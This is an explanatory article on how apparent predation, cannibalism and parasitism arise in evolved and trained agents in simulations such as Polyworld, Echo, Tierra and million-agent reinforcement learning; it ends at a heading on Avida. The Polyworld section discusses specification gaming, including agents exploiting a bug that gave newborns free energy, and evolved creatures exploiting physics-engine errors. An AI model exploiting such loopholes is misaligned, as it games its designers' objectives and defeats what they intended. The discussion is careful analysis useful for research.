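# Emergent predation and cannibalism in multi-agent simulations, and how to interpret apparent hostility

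## What predation, cannibalism and hostility mean in a simulation

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which many separately controlled characters, called agents, act in a shared environment. Biologists use these simulations to study evolution and ecology, and AI researchers use them to train systems or to see how finished systems treat one another. In some simulations, agents have come to attack, kill or eat each other although nobody told them to. Reported cases range from evolving creatures in the 1990s to agents built on language models in 2026. The usual words for this behaviour, "predator", "cannibal" and "hostile", come from zoology and human conflict, and they need narrower definitions before anyone can compare cases.

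In one simple kind of simulated world, food appears at random places on a flat field. Each agent has a store of energy that shrinks with everything it does, even standing still, and is refilled by eating. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and its body becomes food. Besides moving and eating, an agent can strike a neighbour, which uses a little of the striker's energy and drains much more of the neighbour's. Polyworld, the simulator Yaeger described in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, has roughly this design.

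An *attack* is an action that lowers another agent's energy, health or ability to act, whether or not the attacker gains anything. *Predation* is an attack after which the attacker gains resources from the victim. An agent that kills a neighbour and eats the body is a predator, while one that eats a neighbour that has already starved to death is a scavenger. *Cannibalism* is eating members of one's own species or population, including kin, whether the eater killed them or found them dead. In a simulation with only one population, any agent that eats another is a cannibal, because there are no other populations to eat.

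Whether an agent gains energy by killing depends on the simulator's *energy accounting*, its rules for where energy comes from, who spends it and where it goes at birth and death. Suppose that a strike uses 2 units of the attacker's energy, a kill takes five strikes, and a body yields 30 units. The killer gains a net 20 units, as much as it would get from four plants worth 5 each. If the body yields only 8 units, the killer loses 2. The two cases differ only in the yield, not in how gentle the agents are.

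### Selection, reward and prompt

An agent in these simulations might attack its neighbours because of its inherited traits, its training, or text that someone wrote for it.

*Selection* is the process by which variants that leave more copies become common. Each agent carries a genome, a string of numbers or letters that determines how its controller turns sensations into actions. Copying introduces random errors. If agents with a slight tendency to strike eat better and therefore leave more copies, striking spreads without any agent having to want anything. Copying can happen inside the world, whenever an agent has gathered enough to reproduce, or the experimenter can run a trial, compute a score for every agent (its "fitness") and copy the high scorers. Channon and Damper, in *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, class traditional genetic algorithms, which use such scores, as artificial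 selection and contrast them with natural selection systems.

When agents are scored, the nearest thing to a goal is the experimenter's scoring formula, which is outside the agents. An evolved controller might contain a representation of an aim, but complicated behaviour is poor evidence for one. In *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013) evolved simulated prey that gathered into tight swarms, then analysed their controllers. Most of the controllers chose movements using a single sensor that detected whether another prey agent was in front, though an onlooker could easily have thought the swarm wanted safety.

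A *reward* is a number that a training algorithm teaches an agent to increase. Here the same controller changes as it gains experience, with no need for births or deaths. The predators that Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) trained in *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* learned by a standard method called Q-learning. A neural network holds an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step the algorithm nudges that estimate towards what happened:

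$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The reward just received is $r$, the new situation is $s'$, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A predator that receives $r$ for captures learns high estimates for the moves that lead to captures, and it mostly takes the move with the highest estimate. The reward is part of the training program, and a trained network can run without it. The agent keeps the ranking of actions. That ranking can be called a goal in a weak sense, but it doesn't show whether the network represents the prey as something to kill, or as anything more than a pattern on the map that tends to precede reward.

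A language model is a network trained to continue text and then, usually, to follow instructions. A developer turns it into an agent by writing a *prompt*, a text that describes the world, the agent's situation and the available actions. Software carries out the model's answer as a move, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, usually stay fixed throughout. The agent's goal could be in the prompt ("survive as long as you can"), in dispositions that training left in the weights, or in a plan that the model writes during the run. It could also belong to a character in a story that the model is continuing. A prompt about dwindling food and armed strangers resembles the opening of many stories, and the model's training text includes the rest of those stories.

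### What the designer built in and what emerged

Artificial life researchers call a behaviour emergent when it arises from a system's rules but isn't itself one of them. Under a test proposed by Ronald and Sipper (2001), a behaviour is emergent if a designer specifies local interactions, an observer who knows the design describes the global behaviour in different terms, and the behaviour still surprises that observer. They concede that people are easily surprised, so they focus on how hard the observer has to work to get from the design to the behaviour.

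Any such test is hard to apply to an attack because an attack has several parts. The designer may supply the ability to do damage, the rule for when damage occurs, the attacker's benefit from it, or all of these, so "the predators emerged" can be true of only one part.

In the first experiments of Olson and colleagues, the predator has no body. The program leaves 250 prey alone for 250 time steps, then deletes one every 4 steps until about a quarter remain. It picks each victim by a fixed rule, for instance the prey nearest to a random point, or the one nearest to a random point on the outer edge. In another variant, it also periodically deletes all the prey in the densest part of the swarm. The predation is entirely scripted, and only the prey's response evolved. Cohesive swarms appeared in under 1,000 generations when attacks came from outside, but took more than 5,000 when attacks came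 at random points. With no attacks, the prey scattered.

It would be wrong, though, to file all of these predators under "scripted". The 2013 paper goes on to evolve predators alongside the prey, as Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2012) had done in *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior*. In the later version a predator's score over 2,000 steps is

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{2000} (100 - A_t)$$

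where $A_t$ is the number of prey, out of 100, still alive at step $t$. Each victim adds a point for every step that remains, so a kill at step 100 is worth about 1,900 points and a kill at step 1,900 about 100. The attack stays automatic: whenever a predator comes within 5 units of a prey it can see, the program makes an attempt. Only the steering evolves. In the 2012 experiments the chance of a capture was one divided by the number of visible prey around the target, the target included, and predators facing swarms took to picking off the edges, where that number is small. Without this handicap they chased whichever prey was nearest. A hunting tactic emerged in both cases. Hunting did not, since the score asked for it, and the 2012 predators even started from an ancestor that could already track prey in a rudimentary way.

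The predators of the million-agent study are purpose-trained in the same sense, and they have no attack action. A predator can move, turn, stand still, and join or leave a group. If enough members of a group stand within a set radius of a prey, the program counts the prey as caught. If several groups qualify, the largest gets the reward, and its members share it equally. A predator's health starts at 1.0 and drops by 0.01 a step, so it starves after 100 steps without a meal. Yang and colleagues wrote all of these rules, then found that the predator and prey populations rose and fell in linked cycles like those of the Lotka–Volterra equations, the classic ecological model of predators and prey. The cycles depended on learning. When Yang and colleagues switched it off and moved the predators to a world where prey bred faster, prey filled the map so densely that the predators could hardly assemble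 a group, and they starved. Yang and colleagues left cannibalism to future work.

John Holland's model ecosystem, Echo, leaves more open. Hraber, Jones and Forrest give its rules in *The Ecology of Echo*. Resources are letters (a, b, c, d), and an agent's genome is made of these letters, so its body contains resources that other agents can use. An agent copies itself once it has stored enough letters to build another genome. Forrest, in *Ecological Modeling with Echo*, stresses that no explicit fitness function scores the agents. Each agent's genes include an offence tag and a defence tag, which other agents can detect, and a hidden combat condition. When two agents meet, A attacks B if A's combat condition matches the beginning of B's offence tag. The program then compares each agent's offence tag with the other's defence tag and awards $\alpha$ points to A and $\beta$ to B. A's chance of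 winning is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The winner takes all the loser's resources, including the letters in its genome.

B may escape first, with a probability equal to its chance of losing. A stronger attacker is therefore less likely to die than one attacking an equal, but also less likely to kill. With a three-to-one advantage, an attacker kills in about 19% of its attacks ($0.25 \times 0.75$), dies in about 6%, and gets nothing in the rest because the victim has fled. Against an equal, it kills in 25% and dies in 25%.

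Holland's model includes predation by design, including the transfer of the prey's body to the predator, but its agents don't necessarily use it. In *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, Smith and Bedau (2000) started populations from random genomes and ran them for 100,000 time steps. They used a slightly later version of the model, which checks the combat condition against a separate "interaction tag". The agents mostly traded, and in the run Smith and Bedau describe most closely, combat never occurred. At higher mutation rates they saw what they call combat spikes, brief outbreaks of combat that wrecked a trading population. One lasted from about step 43,600 to step 44,200, and no genome survived for more than 20 steps during it.

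All four genomes that Smith and Bedau list from that outbreak carry the letter d as both interaction tag and combat condition, so an agent would attack its own exact copies. This is cannibalism even if one follows Hraber and colleagues in provisionally counting each distinct genome as a species. It may also explain why the spikes were short, though this is an inference from the rules. A lineage that multiplies by eating its neighbours is soon surrounded mostly by its own copies. In another run, which had seven such collapses, the fighting stopped when a genome arose with a two-letter combat condition. The interaction tags had only one letter, so the condition could not match any of them. Without access to the genomes, an observer might have concluded that the agents had learned to live together.

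Polyworld resembles Echo in this respect. Yaeger built predation into the simulation "from the beginning". He gave the creatures a neuron that triggers fighting and made their carcasses turn into food, but left evolution to determine whether any of them would fight.

### Four explanations of an attack

Once we know that an attack occurred and what the designer contributed to it, we still need to ask why the agent attacks. There are four possible explanations.

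The harm may be a *by-product* of a successful behaviour, meaning that it doesn't contribute to the success. A farmer mowing a meadow kills the young hares hidden in the grass, but their deaths don't improve the hay. In the small world, an agent's "strike" output might fire whenever it lunges for food, hurting its neighbours even though it would eat just as well without doing so.

An attack is a *means* when it occurs because it brings something else. An angler kills a trout to eat it, and a gardener pulls up weeds so that the lettuces get the light. The gardener's case matters as much as the angler's, since an agent can benefit from removing a competitor even when there is no body to eat. The "because" in this definition means something different for each kind of agent. For an evolved agent, it means that ancestors who attacked left more copies. For a reward-trained agent, it means that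 attacks preceded reward during training. Neither requires a plan, though either may be compatible with one. For a language-model agent, it may mean that the model wrote down a reason and acted on it, but one still has to ask whether the written reason produced the act.

*Imitation* is behaviour that a language model reproduces from its training text or from a role that the prompt suggests. A child who has just seen a pirate film makes his sister walk the plank off the sofa. He is copying the pirates; he is not angry with her and gains nothing by it. Imitation cannot explain the behaviour of evolved agents or agents trained from scratch on a reward, because they were not trained on text.

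*Hostility* is harm to another sought for its own sake, as when a man scratches his neighbour's car at night though he gains nothing and risks a fine. Words like "murder" and "malice" suggest this explanation, but it needs the most evidence, because a researcher has to show that the agent goes on doing harm when the harm brings it nothing else. The designer's scoring formula is not enough to show this. The score for Olson and colleagues' evolved predators counts missing prey and doesn't mention food or hunger, so read literally it rewards only the deaths of prey. But the formula is a stand-in for eating, and it produced a controller that steers towards prey. Telling the four explanations apart takes experiments, above all ablations, in which the researcher removes one feature of the system and checks whether the attacks persist.

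### Artefacts

An artefact is a behaviour that disappears when somebody corrects an unintended feature of the rules, the reward or the prompt. Whether a behaviour is an artefact depends on whether the designer intended the feature that sustains it, so "artefact" is not a fifth explanation. Artefacts also concern modellers who do not study attacks. In *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) set out to classify the kinds that arise while a model is being built.

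Olson and colleagues report a harmless example of behaviour shaped by an accident of the code. Their evolved prey relied heavily on the sensor just to the right of centre and neglected the matching one on the left. Because of how the programmers had divided the field of view, only the right-hand sensor responded to an animal straight ahead. Relying on it was useful to the prey and didn't reflect a preference for the right-hand side.

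An attack can also be both an artefact and a means of getting resources. In Echo as Hraber and colleagues describe it, a dead agent's resources return to the site, where others can collect them. In the version that Smith and Bedau ran, resources from deaths outside combat returned to the site but no agent could forage for them, so only a killer could gain from another agent's death. Suppose that killing became common under the second rule and vanished under the first. If the programmers had chosen the second rule on purpose, the killing would be a result about worlds without scavengers. If they had introduced it by mistake, the killing would be an artefact, but it would still be a means because the killers did get the resources.

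## The "indolent cannibals" of Polyworld

Larry Yaeger wrote Polyworld at Apple Computer in the early 1990s to test whether simulated animals could evolve complex survival behaviour that nobody had programmed. He hoped the same approach might eventually lead to artificial intelligence. Several of his early worlds filled up with agents that hardly moved, and that mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals" and ran an experiment to find out why they did so well.

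### How an agent sees, acts and spends energy

At every time step, the program draws a 22-by-22-pixel picture of the world from each agent's point of view. The agent receives one row of that picture, typically blended into 1 to 16 values for each of red, green and blue. These values go into its neural network along with its current energy level and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving forward, turning, the width of the field of view, and the brightness of a patch on the front of the body. Each output is between 0 and 1, and eating, mating and fighting start only when their outputs exceed a threshold.

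When Yaeger refers to an agent's "desire" to mate or fight, he means the level of one of these output neurons. The program also colors the agent's body to show these levels, blue for mating and red for fighting, and both other agents and the person at the screen can see the colors.

The genes determine how many neurons each group in the network has, how densely the groups connect, and how fast the connections change with experience. About 2,100 genes are enough for a network of 185 neurons. The connections start at random strengths and then change by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. A child therefore inherits a pattern of wiring from its parents but nothing they learned.

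Two agents can mate only if their bodies overlap and both have their mating output above the threshold. A fight also needs an overlap, but only one of the two has to be fighting. The energy that the victim loses in a step is a product,

$$\text{damage} = k \cdot a \cdot h \cdot s \cdot z$$

where $a$ is the level of the attacker's fighting output, $h$ its current energy, $s$ its strength, $z$ the advantage that its size gives it, and $k$ a constant for the whole world. The energy that an agent itself spends in a step is

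$$\text{cost} = s\left(\sum_{i=1}^{7} c_i a_i + n + f\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the level of each output, $c_i$ the price of that behaviour, $n$ the cost of running the network (which rises with the number of neurons and connections) and $f$ a fixed drain. Strength $s$ appears in both formulas, so a strong agent hits harder but pays more for everything, including eating.

Each agent has two stores of energy. Eating refills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only the first, which Yaeger calls health-energy. When that reaches zero, the agent dies, and whatever remains in the second store becomes food. A victim can therefore die with most of its second store left for the attacker to eat. This transfer was deliberate, but the cannibals also benefited from an unintended feature of how agents were born.

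### What counted as a successful population

A world that starts with random networks can easily die out before anything useful evolves, so Yaeger set a minimum population. Whenever the population falls below it, the program adds a random agent, a child of two agents from a table of the fittest so far, or, rarely, an exact copy of the best agent ever. It ranks agents with a temporary fitness function that gives points for eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy in reserve, and moving. The program divides the points in each category by the maximum possible and multiplies the result by a weight the experimenter chooses.

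A population counts as successful once births replace deaths and the program no longer has to add agents. From then on the score has no effect, and an agent's genes spread only if it survives and mates. Some runs succeed with the first random population, and others never do. All of Yaeger's descriptions of species, including the cannibals, come from successful runs. The cannibal colonies therefore persisted without the score, although it may have favoured their ancestors in some runs because it gave points for eating and mating.

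To count as successful in this sense, a population only needs enough births to keep up with deaths. In an earlier draft of the paper, Yaeger called the behaviour of such populations an "Evolutionarily Stable Strategy", the biologists' term for a strategy that no rare mutant can displace. The published version calls it a "Successful Behavior Strategy", which fits better because the test doesn't check whether a mutant could displace it. The first population to pass, the "frenetic joggers", ran straight ahead at full speed with their eating and mating outputs always on. Their world had plenty of food, no barriers, and edges that wrapped around, so they ran into enough food and mates to sustain the population.

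### Free energy at birth

The cannibals were the second kind of population to recur. They never went far from their parents or their offspring, because an agent that stayed where it was born had everything it needed within reach. Seen from above, large colonies reminded Yaeger of Conway's Game of Life, a program in which patterns of cells grow and die on a grid.

The indolent cannibals were most common in the versions of Polyworld that gave each newborn a good supply of energy without taking any from its parents. Yaeger later explained on *Polyworld Movies*, a page of film clips, that because of this mistake "children became an excellent energy source". For a while he got no other kind of population, and this began to worry him. He then introduced an energy budget, under which a gene sets the fraction of its energy that each parent gives to its child, and the child starts life with the total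 from both parents.

An invented example with one birth and one death shows the difference. Two parents have 100 units of energy each, and their child starts with 60. The child uses 5 units in its first ten steps. One parent then kills it and eats the whole body, spending 4 units on the attack and the meal and gaining 55. The example leaves out other costs.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
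|---|---|---|
| Taken from the parents at birth | 0 | 30 + 30 |
| Added by the simulator at birth | 60 | 0 |
| Energy in the child's body | 55 | 55 |
| Parent that kills and eats the child | 151 | 121 |
| Other parent | 100 | 70 |
| Both parents together | 251 | 191 |

Before the correction, the two parents end up with 51 units more than they started with, so a colony that repeats this often enough needs no plants. After the correction, they lose 9 units each time, so eating their young cannot keep them alive.

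The killer still comes out 21 units ahead, though, because the other parent paid for half of the meal. An agent that ate a child of two strangers would gain 51, exactly as before. The correction took away the colony's subsidy without making it unprofitable for one agent to eat another. (The totals also leave out that a parent which eats its child destroys a copy of its own genes. That loss hardly matters while a replacement is free.)

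### What happened when the dead left no food

To test whether the agents had evolved to farm their children for food, Yaeger changed the program so that a dead agent left nothing for its killer or for scavengers to eat. The same kind of colony still emerged. He concluded that the main evolutionary benefit was "the ready availability of mates, rather than the 'cannibalistic' food supply".

Colonies evolved even in a world without meat, so meat does not explain their success. Access to mates is a plausible alternative under Polyworld's rules. An agent that wanders off has to find a partner with only one row of pixels to guide it, then overlap with it while both agents' mating outputs are on, whereas an agent that stays among its relatives is constantly touching possible partners. In the 1993 talk *PolyWorld*, Yaeger had already called the word "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer" for this reason.

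Yaeger's ablation showed that the colonies could evolve without the meat, but the meat may still have helped when it was available. Its benefit could have added to the other advantage. Yaeger doesn't report how often colonies appeared with and without carcasses, which we would need to know to judge which benefit was larger.

Requiring parents to supply their child's energy nearly eliminated the colonies, but removing the carcasses did not, which is odd because both changes stop a colony from living on its young. Yaeger doesn't say which birth rule was in force when he removed the carcasses. If it was the old one, a possible explanation is that the free energy helped the newborn as well as whoever ate it. Suppose again that a child starts with 60 units and uses half a unit per step. It can live for 120 steps without eating. In Yaeger's larger runs, agents had their first offspring after about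 100 steps, so two such children could grow up, mate and starve, leaving behind young with 60 units each. The line could continue this way without any agent eating. If parents must supply the child's energy, the same couple has only 10 units each left at step 100. Even if they gave it all to their child, it would live for just 40 steps, and the line would die out unless some agent found food. On this reading, the bookkeeping error supported the colonies mostly by feeding the young and only secondarily by feeding those who ate them. This is an inference from the rules, and Yaeger did not test it.

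The killing is harder to explain than the crowding. Yaeger reports that "such species" still emerged without carcasses, but not whether their members attacked one another as often as before. If the attacks became rare, they had been a means of getting meat, though meat was not the reason for the colonies. If the attacks continued, there are at least two other possible explanations. The harm may have been a by-product, because an agent whose fighting output is always on hurts whatever overlaps with it, and in a crowded colony something always does. Or killing may have made room for births, because once Polyworld reaches its maximum population, no agent can be born until another dies. Recording the fighting outputs with and without carcasses could have helped to distinguish these explanations. All of them concern what selection favoured, not what any agent was trying to do.

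### What remained after the correction

Once parents had to supply their offspring's energy, Yaeger saw the behaviour only as "an occasional flare-up near corners of the world". Agents that steer badly get stuck in corners, sometimes for long periods, and a corner full of stuck agents has the same supply of mates as a colony. *Polyworld Movies* contains a similar account from years later. Yaeger writes that the cannibals "were more like lazy, umm, maters", and that he still sometimes saw clusters, including moving ones he calls swarms, but "never again the static, unchanging 'cannibal' populations".

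The permanent colony was therefore an artefact of a rule that Yaeger had not meant to write. Agents still gathered in the last and most complex run in the paper, where small agents stayed together in a swarm that drifted slowly across the world. Yaeger explains that they gathered for the same reason as the cannibals, because partners are easy to find in a crowd, and adds that a drifting crowd also reaches fresh food.

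His names for the species can also obscure cannibalism. The "edge runners", the third recurring kind, ran around the border of the world, mating with runners coming the other way and living partly on the bodies of those that had died along the route. By the definition used here, they were cannibals too. They aren't remembered that way, presumably because they kept moving and did not need to kill. One population evolved to run for most of their lives, then stop late in life and produce three or four offspring with passing runners.

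### Waves of fighting, flight and fighting back

Other Polyworld populations fought without forming colonies. The "dervishes" evolved in a world with open edges, where an agent that ran off the side died at once. They turned in circles, which kept them away from the edges and still brought them into contact with food and mates. The circling lasted for many hundreds of generations, but the level of fighting kept changing. The program shows fighting as red, so Yaeger could watch waves of colour move through several populations, with the most variety at the boundaries between them. According to *Polyworld Movies*, long barriers divided the world into compartments where either most agents fought or most did not, and newcomers arriving through the gap at the end of a barrier would disrupt the prevailing behaviour.

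Yaeger compares this to a continuous prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. He thinks the uniform behaviour of whole groups suggests tit-for-tat, the strategy of doing to the other player what that player did last time. The waves are weak evidence for that. Tit-for-tat is a rule that one individual follows in response to another, while a compartment can turn red because agents that always fight have moved in and left more offspring there. Telling these apart would require recording whether the same agent fights after being struck and stops when its neighbours stop. The waves do show that the design did not fix the amount of fighting, since it varied under the same rules depending on which other agents were around.

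Some agents reacted to attacks within their own lifetimes. Yaeger lists running away and fighting back among the behaviours he saw in more than one simulation, and points out that fighting back takes less energy than fighting all the time. In one of his early clips, an agent ignores a neighbour that leaves it alone, then speeds away from one that attacks it.

The network's inputs are a row of colours, an energy level and a random number, none of which signals an attack as such. An attacker looks redder than a peaceful neighbour, and a victim's energy level falls, so a connection from either input to the moving output would produce flight, which can look like fear. A connection to the fighting output would produce retaliation, which can look like anger. Speeding up at the sight of something was also the first visual response that Yaeger saw evolve, and it could easily have become the basis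 for flight. He did not trace the behaviour to the agents' wiring, so it is unknown which of these connections they used. He notes that the networks of the later swarming agents had not been analysed either, and that they "most definitely should be".

### How far the observations can be checked

Yaeger learned about his agents mostly by watching them. Polyworld could display population sizes, energy flows and the networks of the five fittest agents, but he describes these tools as aids to intuition more than to detailed measurement. The exception was a measure of genetic diversity across the whole population. He grouped agents into species by their behavior, not by this measure, and had not tried to identify the genes by which the species differed. He left for future work an experiment measuring how often and how hard agents attack others depending on how closely related they are. It therefore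 remains unknown whether the cannibals, who lived among their parents and offspring, attacked kin more or less readily than strangers.

Yaeger kept changing the program while he ran these simulations. Some of the results come from an older design in which every neuron connected to every other, and the foraging and swarming agents appeared only after he replaced it. He concedes that anyone, including him, would find it hard to reproduce many of the early runs precisely, even with his saved copies of the code. A large run, with over 300 agents, took about 13 seconds per time step, or roughly a week for 500 generations, which left little time to repeat each condition many times.

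The cannibals turned up in several simulations, and Yaeger writes that whole species emerged with and without various errors in the code. He made the program and the settings files public from the start, and *An Artificial Life System and Computational Ecology*, his page about the software, records that a version for ordinary computers followed in December 2004. Somebody could therefore still make the missing measurements, such as the rate of attacks with and without carcasses, if not on the original colonies then on new ones evolved under the old birth rule.

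### How others have told the story

The cannibals became better known than the ablation. Levy (1992), in the popular book *Artificial Life*, describes a "cannibal cult" whose members seek their own kind "to mate with, fight with, and eat", giving the three activities equal weight. They form "grotesque clumps", where they can do all three without moving. Monash University's *Lectures 11&12* covers the species in one line, saying that the agents "kill, mate with and eat each other all on the spot". It gives no cause and doesn't mention an experiment.

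The story has circulated in AI safety through researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of examples of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies an objective as literally stated without achieving what its designer intended. In the copy of the list published as *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entry "Indolent Cannibals" correctly describes the bookkeeping error, which was that survival required energy "but giving birth had no energy cost". It then describes a sedentary life of "mating in order to produce new children which could be eaten". It mentions mates only as a way "to produce more edible children".

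The entry cites Yaeger's paper but omits the ablation it reports, which reverses his conclusion. Yaeger concluded that mates were the main benefit and meat was secondary, but the entry describes mates as a way to get more meat. The phrase "in order to" also suggests a plan, which no one has looked for in these networks. The entry also omits the fighting and killing, which are the least explained part of the case.

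Only one half of the explanation for the cannibals' behaviour justifies putting them on such a list. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, Krakovna limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Living on energy that the program hands out by mistake is a hack, although it exploited a rule of the simulated world rather than a stated objective, since a successful population was not being scored. Staying close to possible mates is an ordinary solution to the problem of reproducing in Polyworld.

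The same list credits many of its other evolved examples to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. The collection doesn't include the cannibals. Their entry in the list gives its source as an anonymous submission.

Lehman and colleagues describe other cases of free energy. In one, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers that twitched small body parts very fast. The twitching built up errors in the physics calculation, which pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. In another, soft robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which caused the simulator to calculate in coarser time steps. Their lower cells sank into the ground between steps, and the program's correction pushed them upwards, so the robots vibrated across the floor.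 In both cases a flaw in the simulator fully explained the behavior, and the researchers got more realistic movement by patching it. The same kind of explanation is not enough for the cannibals, because Yaeger's ablation showed that a colony could evolve even when its members could not eat one another.

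## Parasites and predators among self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida

Yaeger's creatures could fight because he had given them an output for fighting. Tierra, a simulator that the ecologist Thomas Ray built at about the same time, has no attack action, and its rules forbid one program to alter another. Some programs evolved that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' code, and others then evolved that took over those programs' processors. Both depended on a rule that let any program run any other program's code.

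### How Tierra works

The organisms in Tierra are short programs that copy themselves. They share a block of computer memory, the "soup", which has room for 60,000 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how each program has its own simulated processor, with a pointer that marks the next instruction to carry out. The simulator gives each processor a slice of time in turn. Ray treats processor time as the equivalent of energy and memory as that of living space.

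He wrote one ancestor by hand, 80 instructions long, and placed a single copy in the soup. The ancestor finds its beginning and end and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It allocates a free block of that length, then calls its copying routine, a section of its own code that writes the whole program into the new block one instruction at a time. When it divides, the copy gets its own processor and the parent starts on the next copy.

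After about 400,000 executed instructions, some 375 programs fill 80% of the soup, and the simulator's "reaper" starts killing programs. New programs join the back of a queue, and the reaper kills whichever program is at the front. A program moves forward when it makes an error, so faulty programs tend to die younger than sound ones. A killed program loses its processor and its claim to memory, but its code isn't erased.

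Copying is imperfect. Ray usually set the simulator to flip one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and one anywhere in the soup for every 10,000 executed. The simulator doesn't score the programs. Those that copy themselves quickly, or stay away from the front of the queue, become more common.

Two other rules made exploitation possible. First, only the program that owns a block of memory can write in it, but any program can read or run it. Ray added the write protection because programs in earlier simulations of this kind tended to destroy one another on contact. Second, a jump instruction carries a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of a numbered address, and the processor searches outward through memory for the nearest complementary pattern. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the label 1100, so a call to it carries 0011. The search usually covers 200 to 400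 instructions, several times the length of a program, and doesn't stop at the program's own border.

### From 80 instructions to 45

The label at the ancestor's end is 1110, which differs by one digit from the copying routine's 1100. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 makes them identical. A program born with this mutation takes the start of its copying routine for its own end, calculates its length as 45, and copies only its first 45 instructions into its offspring. The offspring has no copying routine. (The mutation also removes the label of the parent's own routine, so by the rules the parent must already be borrowing a neighbour's.)

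The 45-instruction program cannot reproduce on its own. It has no label matching its call to the copying routine, so the search continues into the surrounding memory. If a complete program is within range, the pointer moves into that neighbour's routine and the processor runs it. The routine copies the block specified by the processor's registers, which still hold the short program's address and length, so the result is another short program. Ray typically saw such parasites within the first few million instructions of a run.

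The parasite consists of the first 45 instructions of the ancestor with one bit changed. It makes the same call that the ancestor makes and contains no code specifically for exploiting other programs. It spreads because it has little more than half as much code to copy. That advantage depends on how the simulator divides processor time. Ray studied the ecology of parasites under settings that favoured short programs, as happens when every program gets an equal slice. He could also make slices grow with program length, which removes or reverses the advantage. He writes that these interactions were "not programmed into the system". This is true of the exploitation itself, but he chose to let programs run each other's code and to favour short ones.

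The parasite runs its host's code on its own processor, in its own time slices, and leaves that code intact, so it does not attack the host under the definition used here. The host is harmed only because parasites multiply faster and fill the memory, which makes the reaper kill it sooner. When hosts become scarce, parasites cannot find the code they need, and the resulting errors move them up the reaper's queue until they die. The hosts then recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in Lotka–Volterra cycles.

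Parasites also kept other programs from disappearing. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths and no mutation, and only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

### Resistance and capture

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little before dying out, whereas next to the ancestor it persisted indefinitely. In freely evolving soups, programs of this length dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite did spread among them. It descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, but seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one of the original instructions. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same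 length against the resistant host, and none could invade. He doesn't explain how the resistance worked or how the successful parasite overcame it.

Some programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, resisted parasites and also used the parasites' processors to copy themselves. One of them, again 80 instructions long, differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and Ray traces its effect to two changes. Normally, a copying routine returns control to the program that called it. The hyper-parasite's routine instead jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop, so a parasite's processor that enters the routine stays inside the hyper-parasite's code. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every copy, while the ancestor measures itself only once. When the captured processor runs that step, the hyper-parasite's address and length replace the parasite's in the registers, and from then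 on the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

A hyper-parasite's capture of a parasite's processor is both an attack, because the parasite loses the use of its processor, and predation, because the hyper-parasite gains all of that processor's time. But the hyper-parasite only runs its ordinary loop and doesn't search for victims. The capture happens when a parasite's processor starts running the hyper-parasite's code.

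Capturing processors may be the reason the hyper-parasite measures itself again for each copy, or it may be a by-product. Measuring again takes extra instructions. The ancestor measures itself only once, so it needs 839 instructions for its first copy and 813 for each later one, a difference of 26. A lineage that runs extra instructions like these for every copy probably gains something from them, and captured processors are the obvious candidate. Ray did not test this, for instance by growing the hyper-parasite against the ancestor with no parasites present.

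Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of closely related programs. Some of their 61-instruction descendants could reproduce only near a similar program, because they got back to their own beginning by jumping to a label at the end of that neighbour. Then 27-instruction "cheaters" evolved that sat between two of these programs and caught the instruction pointer as it passed. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he "had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types."

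### Is "parasite" a metaphor?

Ray called the 45-instruction programs parasites, which implies that they depend on another organism to reproduce and that they do so at its expense. The dependence is literal, since the programs failed when Ray grew them alone but multiplied when he grew them with hosts. One can accept this result without believing that the programs are alive or want anything.

It is less clear that the parasites harm their hosts. Ray calls them "commensal" parasites, which in biology would mean that they benefit without harming the host, and adds that they do no direct harm except as competitors. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, prefer "cheaters", but that word fits no better because it suggests a broken agreement. To justify "parasite" in the full sense, an experimenter would have to compare hosts crowded by parasites with hosts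 crowded by equally fast programs that copy themselves unaided. If both groups of hosts did equally badly, the borrowing itself would be harmless. The hyper-parasites fit the term better, because they take processor time that their victims would otherwise have used to reproduce.

*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024), a review, describes Tierra's parasites, hyper-parasites and immunity, and suggests that the same limited set of interactions occurs in digital and natural worlds. The mechanisms in Tierra give this some support, but part of the similarity comes from sorting the programs into categories taken from ecology.

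### Parasites added by hand in Avida

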